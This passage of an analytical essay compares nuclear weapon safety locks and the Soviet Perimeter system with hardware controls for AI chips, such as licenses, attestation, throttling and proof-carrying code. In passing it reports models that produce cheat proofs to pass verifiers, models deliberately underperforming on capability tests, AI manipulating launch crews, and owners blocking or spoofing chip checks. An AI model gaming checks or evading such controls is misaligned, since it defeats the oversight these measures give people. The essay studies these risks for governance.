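The trajectory signal is also not fully separate from human intent. Spray and Cooper insist that every safety system must trace back to something a person did. For a missile, a crew turns its keys, the launch produces the acceleration, and the acceleration releases the signal. The sensor is meant to confirm that the crew has acted. At Goldsboro, the later steps happened without the human action that should have come first.

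### Perimeter

While the American devices use sensors to hold back a weapon, the Soviet Union reportedly built a system, Perimeter, that used sensors to help release its entire arsenal. Perimeter went into service in 1985 and was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, including Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it, and from researchers who spoke to them, including Blair.

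By these accounts, Perimeter was normally dormant, and the high command had to activate it, presumably in a crisis. Its sensors then monitored light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them, it checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. Working links meant that the commanders were probably alive and could decide whether to launch. If the links were dead, the power to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

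The conditions can be written as one rule:

Launch authority passes to the bunker = activated, and explosions detected, and no contact with commanders.

Accounts differ on how much the system left to its crew. Some former officials said it would launch by itself once the conditions were met, hence the nickname "Dead Hand". Yarynich maintained that the designers had considered full automation and rejected it, and that officers in the bunker would make the final decision. His version seems more plausible, since he knew the system and a state that feared disloyal officers also had reason to fear faulty sensors, but no outsider has been able to inspect the system.

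In either version, Perimeter tests conditions in the world beyond a weapon's own motion, which no PAL or strong link does, and uses the results to change who may give a valid order. Eisenhower's advance permissions to his commanders had a similar effect, but Perimeter would use sensors to help establish that the conditions for the change had been met.

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made war less likely. A Soviet leader who saw an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, confident that the country would still retaliate if the warning proved true and he died. Without it, he might have felt he had to launch at once. The argument is strong when a leader has ten minutes to decide, but it assumes that the sensors and the communications check would not give false results.

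Both measurements are proxies, explosions for an enemy attack and silence for dead commanders. If one of the Soviet Union's own weapons exploded by accident during a crisis in which the system was active, and the blast cut the communications links, both conditions could be met without an attack. An accidental nuclear explosion produces light, shock, radiation and pressure just as an attack does. Sandia's 1959 safety study, as the National Security Archive summarizes it, had warned that such an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". Requiring explosions at several distant places would make the mistake much less likely, but it would still not identify the country that had attacked.

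Errors also have different consequences in the two systems. If a pressure switch in an American bomb closes when it should not, the bomb still needs its other inputs. If Perimeter's sensors erred, they would report a false attack to people, or possibly a machine, whose purpose was to retaliate. Requiring activation in advance limits this danger to crises, but that is when a false report would be easiest to believe.

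### The same flight to another target

Suppose the president orders two strikes with the same type of missile, one on a desert military base and one on a city 50 kilometers beyond it. Both warheads accelerate, coast and slow down within the normal limits, and each strong link receives the pattern it is built to accept. Every safety device gives the same result for both targets, without any fault or trickery.

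Engineers could make the sensing device stricter. A warhead that tracked its own position could stay unarmed outside a permitted area, and a good enough map would exclude the city from that area. But someone would have to draw the map in advance, so it could be out of date, like the lawyers' review of strike plans. With the right sensors and a reliable link to them, a device could detect some changes at the target, but a faulty reading could cause an error, as it could in a system that checks proofs.

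Even accurate information about the target would not settle whether the strike was proportionate or whether the president had the power to order it. A strong link receives 24 events, and Perimeter detects shock waves and silence. None of these inputs relates to why the president wants the target destroyed.

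## What AI chips can check with signatures and measurements

Far more information is available to an AI chip than to a strong link, because every number in the calculation it performs passes through it. In principle, the chip could check how large a training job is, which model it is running and roughly where it is located. But most of the controls that engineers have built or proposed for such chips begin by checking a signature, so they closely resemble the PAL.

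### Firmware, licenses and attestation

To make a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute a number from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the number came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered the message. The chip needs only the public key to check signatures, so a thief who takes it apart finds nothing that can sign a message. Unlike a PAL code, a signature is also tied to the content of a specific message.

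Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its hardware. A chip that requires signed firmware loads a new version only after checking its signature with the manufacturer's public key. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer approved that exact version, but not whether the version has bugs or what the owner will run afterwards.

An operating license is a signed permission to run, usually with an end date. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, adds a budget of computation and lets the chip check the license without contacting anyone. If σ is the signature, β the budget, *T* the expiry date, *n* the number of operations so far and *t* the present time, then:

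Run(*job*) = yes, if σ is a genuine signature on (*job*, β, *T*), *n* ≤ β and *t* ≤ *T*.

The signature shows who approved the job. The budget and the date add two small compliance checks. For these, the chip needs a counter and a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

The expiry date also lets the regulator stop a chip by not sending a renewal, which the owner can't forge. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a "stop" message would be unreliable, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the message.

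Suppose a regulator audits a company and signs a license for one training run on biology papers. The company follows the approved plan exactly, but the finished model is good at designing pathogens. The chip was right to accept every signature, because they were all genuine. The regulator may not have been careless either, since nobody could test the model before it existed. *Resourced Authority* says that hardware cannot judge whether there was harm, and leaves that judgment to a slower process away from the chip.

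Attestation works in the other direction, with the chip proving to an outsider which software it has loaded. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with its own secret key. The outsider compares this fingerprint with the expected one. A match shows that a genuine chip has loaded that exact software, provided nobody has extracted the chip's key. It doesn't show whether the software is safe or what people do with its output.

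### Counting operations and timing signals

A chip can also take measurements itself. Regulators care most about the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable.

Petrie and colleagues propose that each chip attach a signed "receipt" to its results. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 4 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a model. The receipts add up to 9 × 10²⁵, and the developer can show an inspector a signed statement that the total is below 10²⁶ without revealing the exact figure. The chips have to track where each result came from, or they might count the same work twice.

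Receipts can also show that something did not happen, such as a large secret training run. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If receipts for ordinary work and idle time account for 2.5 × 10²⁴ of those, a secret training run on those chips could have used at most about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of 10²⁶.

However, one model might help someone build a weapon while another trained with the same number of operations would not. A developer could also train several networks separately, each below the limit, and combine them in a system that sends each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues admit that the chips could not easily detect this, although they expect splitting a system into smaller networks to make it weaker.

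Chips can also measure how much data they exchange with other chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so a small cluster with a narrow connection to the outside can't contribute much. A rule could exempt such clusters, but this measurement can't distinguish a small cluster forecasting the weather from one running a stolen model.

To check a chip's location, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make a smuggled chip look close, the owner would have to extract its key and put the key in another device near the landmark. Networks also add delays, and Petrie and colleagues expect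 this method usually to identify only the country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a Georgetown University research center, for a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles.

Export controls aim to keep computing power from certain users by restricting where chips go. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any components. The rented chips would still pass every location check.

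The chip can also identify a workload by comparing the fingerprint of the model and its safeguards with a list of approved fingerprints. This identifies the model much more reliably than counting operations. But someone has to evaluate the model before adding it to the list, and the fingerprint will still match if researchers later discover that the model is dangerous.

### An enclosure, a processor and a ruleset

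Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine these checks in one device. Petrie and colleagues describe them in a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The aim is to let rival states verify claims about each other's AI work without revealing their secrets, as they could through an inspector they both trusted.

The AI chip and its memory sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tries to open it, a detection system wipes the device's secrets, including the key that signs its reports. The system can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip, much as the later PALs disabled a bomb. The designers keep this system separate from everything else so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

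A second chip, the guarantee processor, shares the enclosure and sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all data and instructions passing in either direction and part of the AI chip's internal state, and it can encrypt and sign what comes out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, adds that this processor must be fast enough to perform its checks and must withstand physical attacks that get through the enclosure. States would also want assurance that it had no hidden backdoor. Petrie and colleagues propose an open design and would let experts take sample devices apart to compare them with the published plans.

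The guarantee processor's firmware can contain a programmable ruleset, which authorized parties can update. In the strictest arrangement, the processor blocks any operation that would break a rule. Owners could instead use the device only to prove claims about their work, or they could commit to a rule for a fixed period and let others verify that they had done so.

Besides operation counts, a developer could prove which data went into a model, that certain safeguards were running when people used it, or that its weights, the numbers produced by training, had only ever gone to particular devices. An outside evaluator could test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions, and both would learn only the score.

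Some of these claims are much harder to establish than others. A developer might train a model to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call guarding against this a very difficult open problem. They also suggest that a flexHEG in a military drone could confirm which limits on behavior its software contained. For this to work, the owner would have to be unable to replace the chip when a war began, which they also consider very difficult to ensure.

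The proposed rules divide as follows.

| Proposed rule | What the device tests | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run needs a license | A signature and an end date | Authority, with a time limit |
| Several states must approve a particular run | Their signatures on that run | Authority |
| A workload that authorities have signed as "safe" may always run | Their signature on that workload | Authority |
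| The chip works only in permitted places | The response time of a landmark | Compliance, for location only |
| No model may exceed a training limit | The number of operations in the receipts | Compliance, for quantity only |
| A small, isolated cluster may run without a license | Its size and its outside connection | Compliance, for configuration only |
| A powerful model may run only with certain safeguards | Whether the safeguards are in place | Compliance, if the safeguards are the right ones |
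| Training stops if the model scores too high on a capability test | The score | Compliance, based on what the model can do |

A rule that a device may run only workloads signed as "safe" is easy to misclassify, because the rule mentions safety but the device checks only the signature. If the authorities wrongly judged a workload safe, the device will still run it. The signature is like the attorney general's code in a bomb, except that it is tied to one particular action.

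The capability test comes closest to a full compliance check because its score is evidence about what the model could do later, which is part of the prediction *p*. But the score is evidence only about the tasks in the test. A chip that demanded a formal proof would have to check something much stronger than a score.

David Dalrymple, who originated the concept and co-wrote the report, originally hoped the device could enforce rules that many states had agreed on by itself, without any authority needing to know who owned a chip or where it was. He and his coauthors now think this is probably infeasible, at least at first. Malicious intent, they write, "is not a technical property observable on-chip", and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a device to test them against an adversary. So some information has to leave the device, and early versions would probably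 need physical inspections too.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes a more gradual control. With two colleagues at Princeton University, Ma and Forzani designed circuits that slow language models but barely affect most other work on the chip.

The circuits restrict access to memory. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt in one large batch, then generates its answer piece by piece. The first phase reuses a lot of data from the L2 cache, a shared store on the chip, so shrinking the cache slows it. Delaying the cache's responses slows the second phase, which depends on how quickly each piece of data arrives.

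The researchers tested ten possible restrictions in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip, using calculations typical of three openly available models. Cutting the usable cache to an eighth slowed the first phase by 80 percent and the second by 3 percent. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the first phase by 3 percent and the second by 80 percent. Two other restrictions, on the cache's output and on the memory inside each core, slowed the first phase by about two thirds. Each of the four needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a tiny addition to a chip of this size.

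The slowdown takes full effect after 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The paper gives the upper figure as about 50 milliseconds, but at the chip's 1.41 gigahertz, 80,000 cycles take only about 57 microseconds, so the control is faster than reported.

They also ran six programs unrelated to language models, such as scientific and graphics software. Most lost far less speed than the language model. The exception was a physics simulation, which also relies on the memory inside the cores and so lost speed when that memory was restricted. Switching off cores instead slowed nearly everything.

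This selectivity comes from how language models use memory. The restrictions would slow a model helping a doctor as much as one planning a cyberattack, and they would hardly affect a dangerous simulation that used memory differently. Somebody or something else has to decide when to apply them. Ma and Forzani leave that problem to others, but they mention a classifier on the chip, which would need advances in understanding how models work, or a signed signal from a trusted authority. The signed signal would be an authority check, but it would also be a "stop" message that an owner might block, and they acknowledge that adversaries may try.

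They also assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits. They tested models answering prompts but did not test training. They expect similar results on newer chips but say the exact effects may differ. With an 80 percent slowdown, the same work takes five times as long. This allows time for an investigation, but an owner with five times as many chips could make up the loss unless the authority slowed those as well.

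### What manufacturers had built by late 2026

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that became generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid, an open-source program that customers install on their servers reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, cryptographic attestation also confirms that the components are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and communication delays.

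On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool at neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties for customers who failed to comply. Nvidia also plans to inspect sites in person. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, so it can help an inspector discover that a chip has moved but does not stop the chip from working.

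Other parts of the flexHEG idea have reached the prototype stage. Engineers have used existing security features to run private evaluations in which neither side sees the other's secrets. The throttling circuits exist in a simulator. The complete flexHEG, with an enclosure meant to resist a determined state, is still a proposal.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and finds that most of the highly feasible ones monitor chips or support administrative enforcement. Software location checks are feasible in the near term. On-chip operation counters, proofs of how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches, and licenses enforced by the chip itself all still need research, although a government could already run a licensing scheme with paperwork alone.

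*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that progress is slow because the main difficulty is persuading chipmakers to take part before governments force them to. This explanation fits the history of location tracking fairly well, as the dispute over US legislation shows. It is less convincing for operation counts and off-switches, which even a willing manufacturer would have to develop.

### The Chip Security Act

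The main US bill on such controls is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

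The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not require companies to add location tracking or a remote shut-off. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text from the bill that supports that reading. The text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but the mechanism can be a periodic inspection of the site where the chips are supposed to be. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence beforehand.

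The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, neither of which involves checking what a chip computes. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed people, that the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defense bill. The act had not become law by then, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

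### Privacy, power and blocked work

A processor that reads everything entering and leaving a chip would be well suited to spying. Petrie and colleagues reply that their design reduces each report to the minimum, such as "below the limit" instead of the full record of a training run. A chip could also time a landmark's signals itself and report only that it was in a permitted area. They add that verification alone would give states no new coercive power, since determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This last reply is weaker, because surveillance built into every chip is much cheaper than surveillance a state has to organize itself. Fleet Intelligence is also less private than the design they propose, because it sends its data to the manufacturer.

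The designers are more worried about enforcement, and concede that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices. A government that ran the landmarks could shut down a particular company's chips by not answering them. The designers suggest that chips could contact landmarks anonymously and accept answers from several countries' landmarks. They admit that anonymity would help only if the landmarks' operators agreed to answer anonymous requests. They would also require several major states to approve every rule, which protects better against one abusive government than against several that agree.

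Legitimate work could stop even if nobody abused the system. A hospital would lose the use of its chips if a clerical error let its license lapse. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset, or "bill of rights", that a device falls back on when its license runs out. Small clusters and approved workloads would keep running. But the designers could not easily force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it might be permanent. Ma and Forzani's circuits offer a milder response to an uncertain threat, since a false alarm would slow the hospital's models without stopping them.

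Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip cannot distinguish some legitimate work from harmful work. For example, a security company and a criminal gang may run the same model on the same software to look for the same flaws, the company to repair them and the gang to exploit them. A rule that blocked the gang would also block the company. Petrie and colleagues suggest using inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence to supply the missing context. People would then have to judge what the computation was for, as they do with a nuclear order.

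## How a device can check a proof that an action is safe

A chip that runs every workload a regulator has signed will also run the ones the regulator misjudged. Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1990s with programs from strangers. A computer could check the signature on a program before running it. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, called this weak because it depends on "personal authority", and even trusted people sometimes make mistakes or act maliciously. He proposed checking the program itself, with help from whoever had written it.

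### A program that comes with a proof

Proof-carrying code is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys a stated policy. The consumer, who owns the computer, publishes a policy that defines exactly what counts as safe. The producer, who may be anyone, including an enemy, writes a program and a proof that the program obeys the policy, and sends both. The consumer runs a small checker on the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

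In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee first tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network data an application wants. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program can damage the rest of the system.

They explain the method with a simpler example. A kernel keeps a table in which each user has an entry of two words, a tag and a data word. A user may install a program that reads his own entry, but the program must not touch anyone else's, and it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. If *r* is the address of the tag and the data word is 8 bytes further on, the policy grants:

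*r* and *r* + 8 are readable; if the tag is not zero, *r* + 8 is writable.

Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes to the data word. The consumer's computer works backwards through the instructions to derive a statement that must be true for the program to be safe. In this case, *r* must be readable and, if the tag is not zero, *r* + 8 must be writable. The policy grants exactly that, so the proof is short. If someone deletes the instruction that tests the tag, the derived statement requires *r* + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. That does not follow from the policy, so no valid proof of it exists.

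The consumer derives the statement to be proved from the code it received, so a forger gains nothing by attaching a valid proof about some other program. Necula concludes that tampering either makes the check fail or leaves a program that still obeys the policy.

The checker does not take the producer's identity as an input, so it refuses a program from an honest expert who made a mistake and accepts one from a criminal who supplies a valid proof. The accepted program can still do only what the policy allows. The consumer still has to trust the checker, the policy and the computer that runs the checker.

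The consumer had to check a filter's proof only once, which took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed. Necula reports that these filters were ten times faster than equivalent ones in a standard system that checked each memory access as it happened.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. To check it, a computer goes down the list and compares each step with the rules. To find it, somebody has to choose the steps. If there were ten possible choices at each of 30 steps, there would be 10³⁰ possible lists, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years to go through them. Checking the right list would take 30 comparisons. (The numbers are illustrative, and real provers don't search blindly.)

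Tegmark and Omohundro describe ways to shorten the search for a proof, such as splitting the proof into parts. A proof that requires 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion possible combinations. If a prover can split it into two separate halves of 20 choices each, it has only about 2 million combinations to try.

Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a small checker is the one for Metamath, a system for writing mathematics formally. This checker has 300 lines of code and can check proofs in all of mainstream mathematics. People can read 300 lines carefully, so Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI system write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Nobody would have to understand the proof or trust the system that produced it. Even a system trying to cause harm could not make a false statement provable.

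A PAL code is also easy to check and hard to find, but it is hard to find because its digits are random. A proof is hard to find because every step has to be true of the particular program or action. Someone who stole a proof could use it only for that program or action, whereas a stolen code works for any command.

### Provable contracts and the launch manuals

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this method from programs to physical actions through provable contracts, which build the check into secure hardware. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. The design software would produce a design only with a proof that it was safe for people. The DNA synthesizer would require its own proof before making the virus, and the drones would require one before flying, so bribing one technician would not be enough to carry out the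 attack.

They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories this way before AI chips. One reason is the risk that AI systems could manipulate launch personnel. They also consider it dangerous for any small group to be able to cause a catastrophe, and they don't want AI systems to have that power either.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose putting precise launch conditions into hardware, but they don't say whether a presidential order would be one of them. If it were, a launch would have to pass the contract's compliance check as well as the existing authority check. If the other conditions were enough on their own, the system would resemble the fully automatic version of Perimeter. They presumably want to require the order, since they don't want machines to hold this power, but a designer would have to specify that.

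They also use the disputed story of the eight zeros to show how poorly people have protected critical infrastructure, and they say it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Both examples concern authority. A lock that provably could not be opened without the code would be a better PAL than any in service, but it would still check only whether the user was authorized, not whether the action was safe.

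### Every state that fits the readings

The compliance check in the opening section took the state of the world, *s*, as an input. A real device has only sensor readings, and many different states may fit the same readings. A model may also predict a range of outcomes instead of one. Let *o* be the readings, S(*o*) the set of all states consistent with them, and M(*s*, *a*) the set of outcomes that the world model predicts if the device takes action *a* in state *s*. Then:

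Permit(*a*, *o*) = yes, if for every *s* in S(*o*) and every *p* in M(*s*, *a*), the outcome *p* meets the specification.

The device thus refuses an action if even one state that fits the readings could lead to a forbidden outcome. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for similar caution. Their world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should err towards including impossible outcomes rather than omitting possible ones. They similarly suggest that the model can list possible human behaviors instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier can check the specification for each one. They would also accept weaker guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

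The example of a water tank is simple enough to work through in full. The tank holds 100 liters, and the specification requires the level to stay at or below 90. The gauge reads 60 liters and is accurate to within 2, so the true level is between 58 and 62. When the valve is open, water flows in at no more than 5 liters a minute, and nothing else fills the tank.

Someone asks the device to open the valve for 5 minutes. The proof has three steps: the level is now at most 62; the valve adds at most 5 per minute × 5 minutes = 25; and 62 + 25 = 87, which is at most 90. The level only rises while the valve is open, so if it is within the limit at the end, it was within the limit throughout. The device accepts the command.

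For 6 minutes, the sum is 62 + 30 = 92, so no proof exists. The device therefore refuses the command, even if the plant's director or the president has signed it.

The 6-minute command might well have been harmless. If the true level were 58 liters and the water flowed at 4 liters a minute, the tank would end up at 82. But the device can't rule out a starting level of 62 liters and the full flow. With better information, it could accept more commands. If the gauge were perfect, the highest possible level after 6 minutes would be exactly 90, and the device would open the valve. A reliable upper limit of 4.6 liters a minute on the flow would have the same effect, because 62 + 27.6 is 89.6.

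A signature may still be necessary, because the proof shows only that filling the tank is safe, not that someone entitled to the water wants it filled. A prankster could prove that 5 minutes is safe as easily as the director could. Hardware that checks both authority and compliance would reject the prankster's command because it is unsigned, and would also reject the director's 6-minute command because it comes without a proof.

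The proof about the tank also expires, because it covers only one moment. If two people each send a 5-minute command with a proof based on the same reading of 60 liters, each proof is valid on its own, but carrying out both commands in turn could bring the level to 112 liters and flood the floor. So the device has to take a new reading before each action, or count the water it has already approved. Necula and Lee, by contrast, could check a filter once and run it forever because their proof covered every packet that might arrive.

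An engineer could write a small program that reads the gauge, opens the valve for one minute if the reading is 83 liters or less, and then repeats. If the gauge is accurate to within 2 liters, the true level is at most 2 liters above the reading, and a minute adds at most 5, so the level never passes 83 + 2 + 5 = 90 liters. This proof covers every possible reading, so the device needs to check it only once.

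### What a monitor can enforce by stopping things

A simpler device might do without proofs and shut the valve when the gauge reads 88, at which point the true level is at most 90. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, analyzed monitors of this kind, which watch a program's steps as they happen and halt the program if it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

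A safety property, in the technical sense, is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where a violation occurs at a definite point and nothing that follows can undo it. One example is "The level never passes 90 liters." Another, from Schneider, is that a program must not send messages after it has read a certain file. To enforce that rule, the monitor only needs to track whether the program has read the file and, if it has, halt the program at its first attempt to send.

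"Every customer who pays will eventually get the service" is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the service could still arrive, so the monitor should never halt the seller's program. Halting it would ensure that the service never arrives. A rule against leaking secrets is not a safety property either, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only the actual run.

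Schneider's result applies to the always/never requirement for nuclear weapons. "Never work without a proper order" is a safety property, and a monitor could satisfy it by blocking everything. "Always work when properly ordered" requires something to happen, which a monitor can't bring about by stopping things. Adding a deadline doesn't make the requirement enforceable. Schneider points out that a rule such as "nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is technically a safety property, since the violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

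Stopping the action also has to be physically possible. A monitor can shut a valve halfway through filling a tank, but US missiles cannot be recalled after launch. If an action can't be stopped once it starts, the device has to finish its check beforehand, so it needs a prediction of what the action will do.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) found that Schneider's original class included some policies that no monitor can enforce. The class is therefore an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce by watching a program and halting it.

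### Safe programs that nobody can prove safe

Unlike a monitor, a device that examines a program before running it can consider everything the program might do. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. A tank controller might carry out a long calculation and, if the calculation ever ends, open the valve for an hour. To decide whether this controller is safe, the device would have to determine whether the calculation ends.

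Hamlen and colleagues considered devices that must, in finite time, accept every program that obeys a policy and reject every other program. Such a device can enforce a policy only if a general method exists for deciding whether any given program obeys it. This excludes policies that depend on most of the interesting questions about what programs do.

Requiring a proof avoids this limit because the device only has to check whether the proof is valid, not work out for itself whether the program is safe. It can check the proof by going through the steps once. The producer has to find the proof, and if he finds none, the program does not run.

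| | The producer supplies a valid proof | The producer supplies none |
|---|---|---|
| The program obeys the policy | It runs | The device refuses it |
| The program breaks the policy | Impossible, if the proof rules are sound | The device refuses it |

The drawback is in the upper right cell. If the controller's calculation never ends but no mathematician can prove this, the device will always reject the controller even though it is harmless.

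Tegmark and Omohundro think a device should refuse any program that comes without a proof of safety. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it. This is persuasive when no proof exists, but sometimes a proof exists and nobody has found it, so the device will refuse some safe programs. For example, a controller with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. A proof that went through them one by one would exist in theory, but it would have more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe.

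Producers can often avoid a refusal by changing the program. Necula and Lee note that adding a check that runs with the program makes the proof easier but slows the program somewhat. If the controller's author adds one line that keeps the valve shut unless the gauge reads 60 or less, and another that shuts it permanently after 5 minutes, the proof no longer has to cover the calculation.

In a nuclear system, requiring a proof would reverse the presumption that orders are lawful, because the weapon would stay locked until someone proved that the strike met the specification. If the staff could not find a proof in the ten minutes before incoming missiles landed, the country could not retaliate, even if the strike complied.

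Proofs can also establish properties that a monitor can't enforce, because a proof can cover all of a program's possible runs. In principle, a producer could prove that a program leaks no secrets or always finishes its work. Necula hoped to extend his method to properties such as freedom from deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. Schneider left open how much more such methods could enforce.

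### AI systems as provers

Everything so far assumes that someone can produce the proofs. Necula and Lee generated theirs automatically but warned that no method can do so for all programs, which they called one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to remove this obstacle, and the evidence since then partly supports them.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) tested whether language models could write both a program and a proof that it met a formal specification. One task was to add two binary numbers. The specification required the answer to consist of zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the inputs, but let the model choose the method. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. They worked in Dafny, Verus and Lean, three systems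 for writing verified programs.

In DafnyBench, an older test, the model is given a finished program and only has to fill in the missing hints that the Dafny checker needs. The best model in the original study solved about 68 percent of the programs. Bursuc and colleagues report 96 percent, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this figure counts a program as solved if any of the models they tested solved it. The best single model solved about 89 percent.

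*AxDafny* (2026) tested an AI agent on harder problems from programming competitions, for which it had to write verified programs in Dafny.

| Test | What the AI system had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, in Dafny | Program and proof | 82% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, in Verus | Program and proof | 44% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, in Lean | Program and proof | 27% |
| DafnyBench, best single model | Missing proof hints | About 89% |
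| *AxDafny*, easy competition problems | Program and proof | 75% |
| *AxDafny*, medium competition problems | Program and proof | 52% |

The figures from Bursuc and colleagues date from September 2025, so newer models probably do better. In pure mathematics, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the leading provers succeed on more than 90 percent of a standard set of olympiad-level statements. It also notes that code verification has fewer tests and that none is yet standard.

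The gap between Dafny and Lean matters for hardware because Dafny, which scored highest, is harder to fit into a small, trustworthy device. Dafny's user supplies hints, and an automatic solver looks for the rest of the proof. A device that relied on this large, complicated solver would have to trust it and do part of the search itself. Lean builds an explicit proof that a much smaller program can check, which is closer to what Necula had in mind. The comparison is rough because the Lean tasks included thousands that required several functions to work together, while most of the others required one.

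Some models also generated cheats instead of valid proofs. For example, Lean has a keyword that marks a proof as unfinished, and a careless test might count a proof containing it as complete. Bursuc and colleagues added a screen for such tricks, including several they discovered during their experiments. The cheats are good evidence for Necula's assumption that the consumer should not trust the producer.

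The *AxDafny* results also show how narrow a proof can be. The agent produced 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems, and the researchers translated these into the programming language Python and ran the competitions' original tests on them. Only 38 passed, while 83 took too long and 6 used too much memory. None failed for giving a wrong answer. The specifications defined the correct answer but set no time limit. Python is slow, which may account for some of the failures. But a valve controller that gives the right command a minute late can still overfill the tank, so its specification would have to include a time limit.

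All of these tasks concern software, where the program's text and the language's rules describe everything that matters. The results provide little information about how to obtain a world model for a drone or a DNA synthesizer. For something like the tank, today's systems could surely find the proof, which takes three lines of arithmetic.

### From software checkers to hardware

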